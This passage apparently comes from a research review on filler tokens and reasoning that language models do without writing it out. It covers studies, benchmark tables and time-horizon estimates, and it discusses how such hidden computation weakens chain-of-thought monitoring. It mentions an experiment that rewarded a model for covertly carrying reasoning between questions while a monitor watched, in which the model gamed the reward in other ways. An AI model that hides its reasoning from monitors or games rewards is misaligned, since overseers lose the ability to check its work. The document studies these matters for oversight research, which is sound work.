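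The dots take about as much arithmetic as the written reasoning. But because they are fixed in advance, the computer can process them all in parallel, and information still only moves upward through the layers. If the model generates the dots itself, the passes happen one after another, but each outputs only a dot, which carries no information about the result to the next pass. A trace of 100 dots therefore adds total work and storage, but no useful serial depth.

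Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing a model's written reasoning with dots gave it no benefit. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and co-authors showed that small transformers could learn to use dots and, on certain tasks, do as well with them as with written reasoning. The models needed special training on examples whose steps could run in parallel. Pause tokens also worked best when models had them from the start of training. Adding them only later gave mixed results.

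*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains "abstract" tokens to serve as a reasoning trace. If the model chooses these tokens one at a time, they can carry results from one pass to the next. Unlike dots, they can therefore lengthen the chain of serial computation, even if people can't read them.

### Filler tokens in recent models

By 2025 some large models benefited from filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found this in several Gemini and Claude models. In one of his tests, counting up to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. He also found that repeating the problem could help.

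Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the effect in two open models, where they could look inside:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54%, 72% | not given |
| The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, added | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| The last letter of a state capital | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
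| A chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

*The first three rows give one example of each type of question.*

In the tasks with two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the lens usually still showed both numbers but not the sum.

To test whether the answer depended on these states, the researchers took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to be recalled and copied the stored states at the dots from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the states came from rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The states at the dots therefore clearly influence the answer but usually don't determine it.

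The gains on the equations are compatible with the claim that filler adds no serial depth. Each equation needs the result of the one before, but a chain of about four steps can fit into DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as they did without it, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler may therefore have made the existing steps more reliable without allowing a longer chain, although Brauer and colleagues compared the patterns only visually and on one task.

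The benefit is far from universal. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations and multiplications of four-digit numbers. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. Some of their results were:

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
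|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2%, 26.2% | 33.2%, 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, the most of any model. But the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves in that case, and the result may reflect which responses they could use.

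A gain from filler also doesn't prove that the model used the filler to work on the question. In one test with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The extra tokens may have changed how the model distributed its attention. Some fillers also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. Lists of animals or fruits lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, and the model stopped following the answer format.

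*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to benefit most. The same caution applies here, since many such questions test knowledge and require little calculation. Brauer and colleagues have better evidence of useful computation, because they found the intermediate values and changed answers by moving them. On their tasks, filler placed before the question didn't help.

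### How long a task a model can do without writing

A *time horizon* describes what a model can do in terms of human working time. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, then estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A typical curve for this is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of three minutes and *b* = 1, the model would succeed on 75% of one-minute tasks, 50% of three-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks.

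*Think Fast* (June 2026) estimates horizons for models that must answer without written reasoning. It also compares the number of reasoning tokens a model uses on a problem with how long humans take to solve it and how accurately models answer it without reasoning. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rank correlation between token count and accuracy without reasoning was about −0.7, so problems that prompt long traces tend to be ones that models can't solve in a single pass. This supports using average trace length as a rough sign of how far a problem exceeds what a model can do in one pass. But trace length may also reflect how unfamiliar a problem is, as it seemed to in the maze experiments.

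Estimates for models before GPT-6 Astra put the time horizon without reasoning at two to three minutes, doubling roughly once a year. Early estimates for Astra are about 30 minutes, an increase that would have taken three to four years at the earlier rate.

Those estimates come from competition-style mathematics, where a model may have seen the problems in training. Informal tests with newly written questions make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. One question starts from Belgrade's airport. The model has to recall that the airport bears the name of the inventor Nikola Tesla, count the five letters in "Tesla", and name the element with atomic number 5, which is boron. With no reasoning tokens, Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, compared with 30% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the question described Belgrade as the last national capital down the Danube, Astra's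 accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's fell to 20%. These are only a few questions, but they suggest that Astra can take more hops than Sol in one pass, though it also soon reaches a limit.

If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the size of the jump is hard to explain by depth alone. Astra reportedly loops its layers (Fortune, 2026). Looping could help more than the added depth suggests, because a bridge that forms late could still reach the layers that store the second fact on a later pass. Better training could also have made each layer more useful. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without access to the model, but under either one, two networks of similar depth could differ greatly in what they can do without writing out steps.

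### Written steps that training moves inside

Developers can train a model to stop writing its steps. As Baherwani and colleagues recount, Yuntian Deng and co-authors first trained models to imitate a step-by-step reasoner internally, across layers instead of tokens. In 2024 they used a simpler method that gradually removes written steps during training. If the training solutions have six steps, the model first learns to write all six, then only the last five, then the last four, until it writes only the answer. At each stage it has to do a little more computation within its forward passes to keep getting the answer right. Models trained this way solved more than half of GSM8K's arithmetic problems with no visible reasoning.

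The step count for such a problem falls from six to zero, but the problem still requires the same operations. The model may carry them out in its layers, or training may have taught it a different method. A count of zero is consistent with both, so it doesn't show that the model did no intermediate work.

Ordinary improvements can have a similar effect. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI's models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable, although they call accuracy without written reasoning an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

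Some kinds of training do not move computation out of the written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, but neither method produced a lasting benefit. They also rewarded the model for using its reasoning on one question to help answer a second, while a monitor penalised any visible sign of this. The model earned the reward in other ways, without hiding any reasoning about the second question in the first trace.

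Changes in trace length between model generations are therefore ambiguous. If a new model writes half as many tokens as its predecessor and is just as accurate, it may have dropped unnecessary steps, or it may do more computation in each forward pass. Testing both models on the same problems with reasoning turned off would help distinguish the two explanations. If the new model does much better than its predecessor in that test, it probably carries out some of the missing steps internally.
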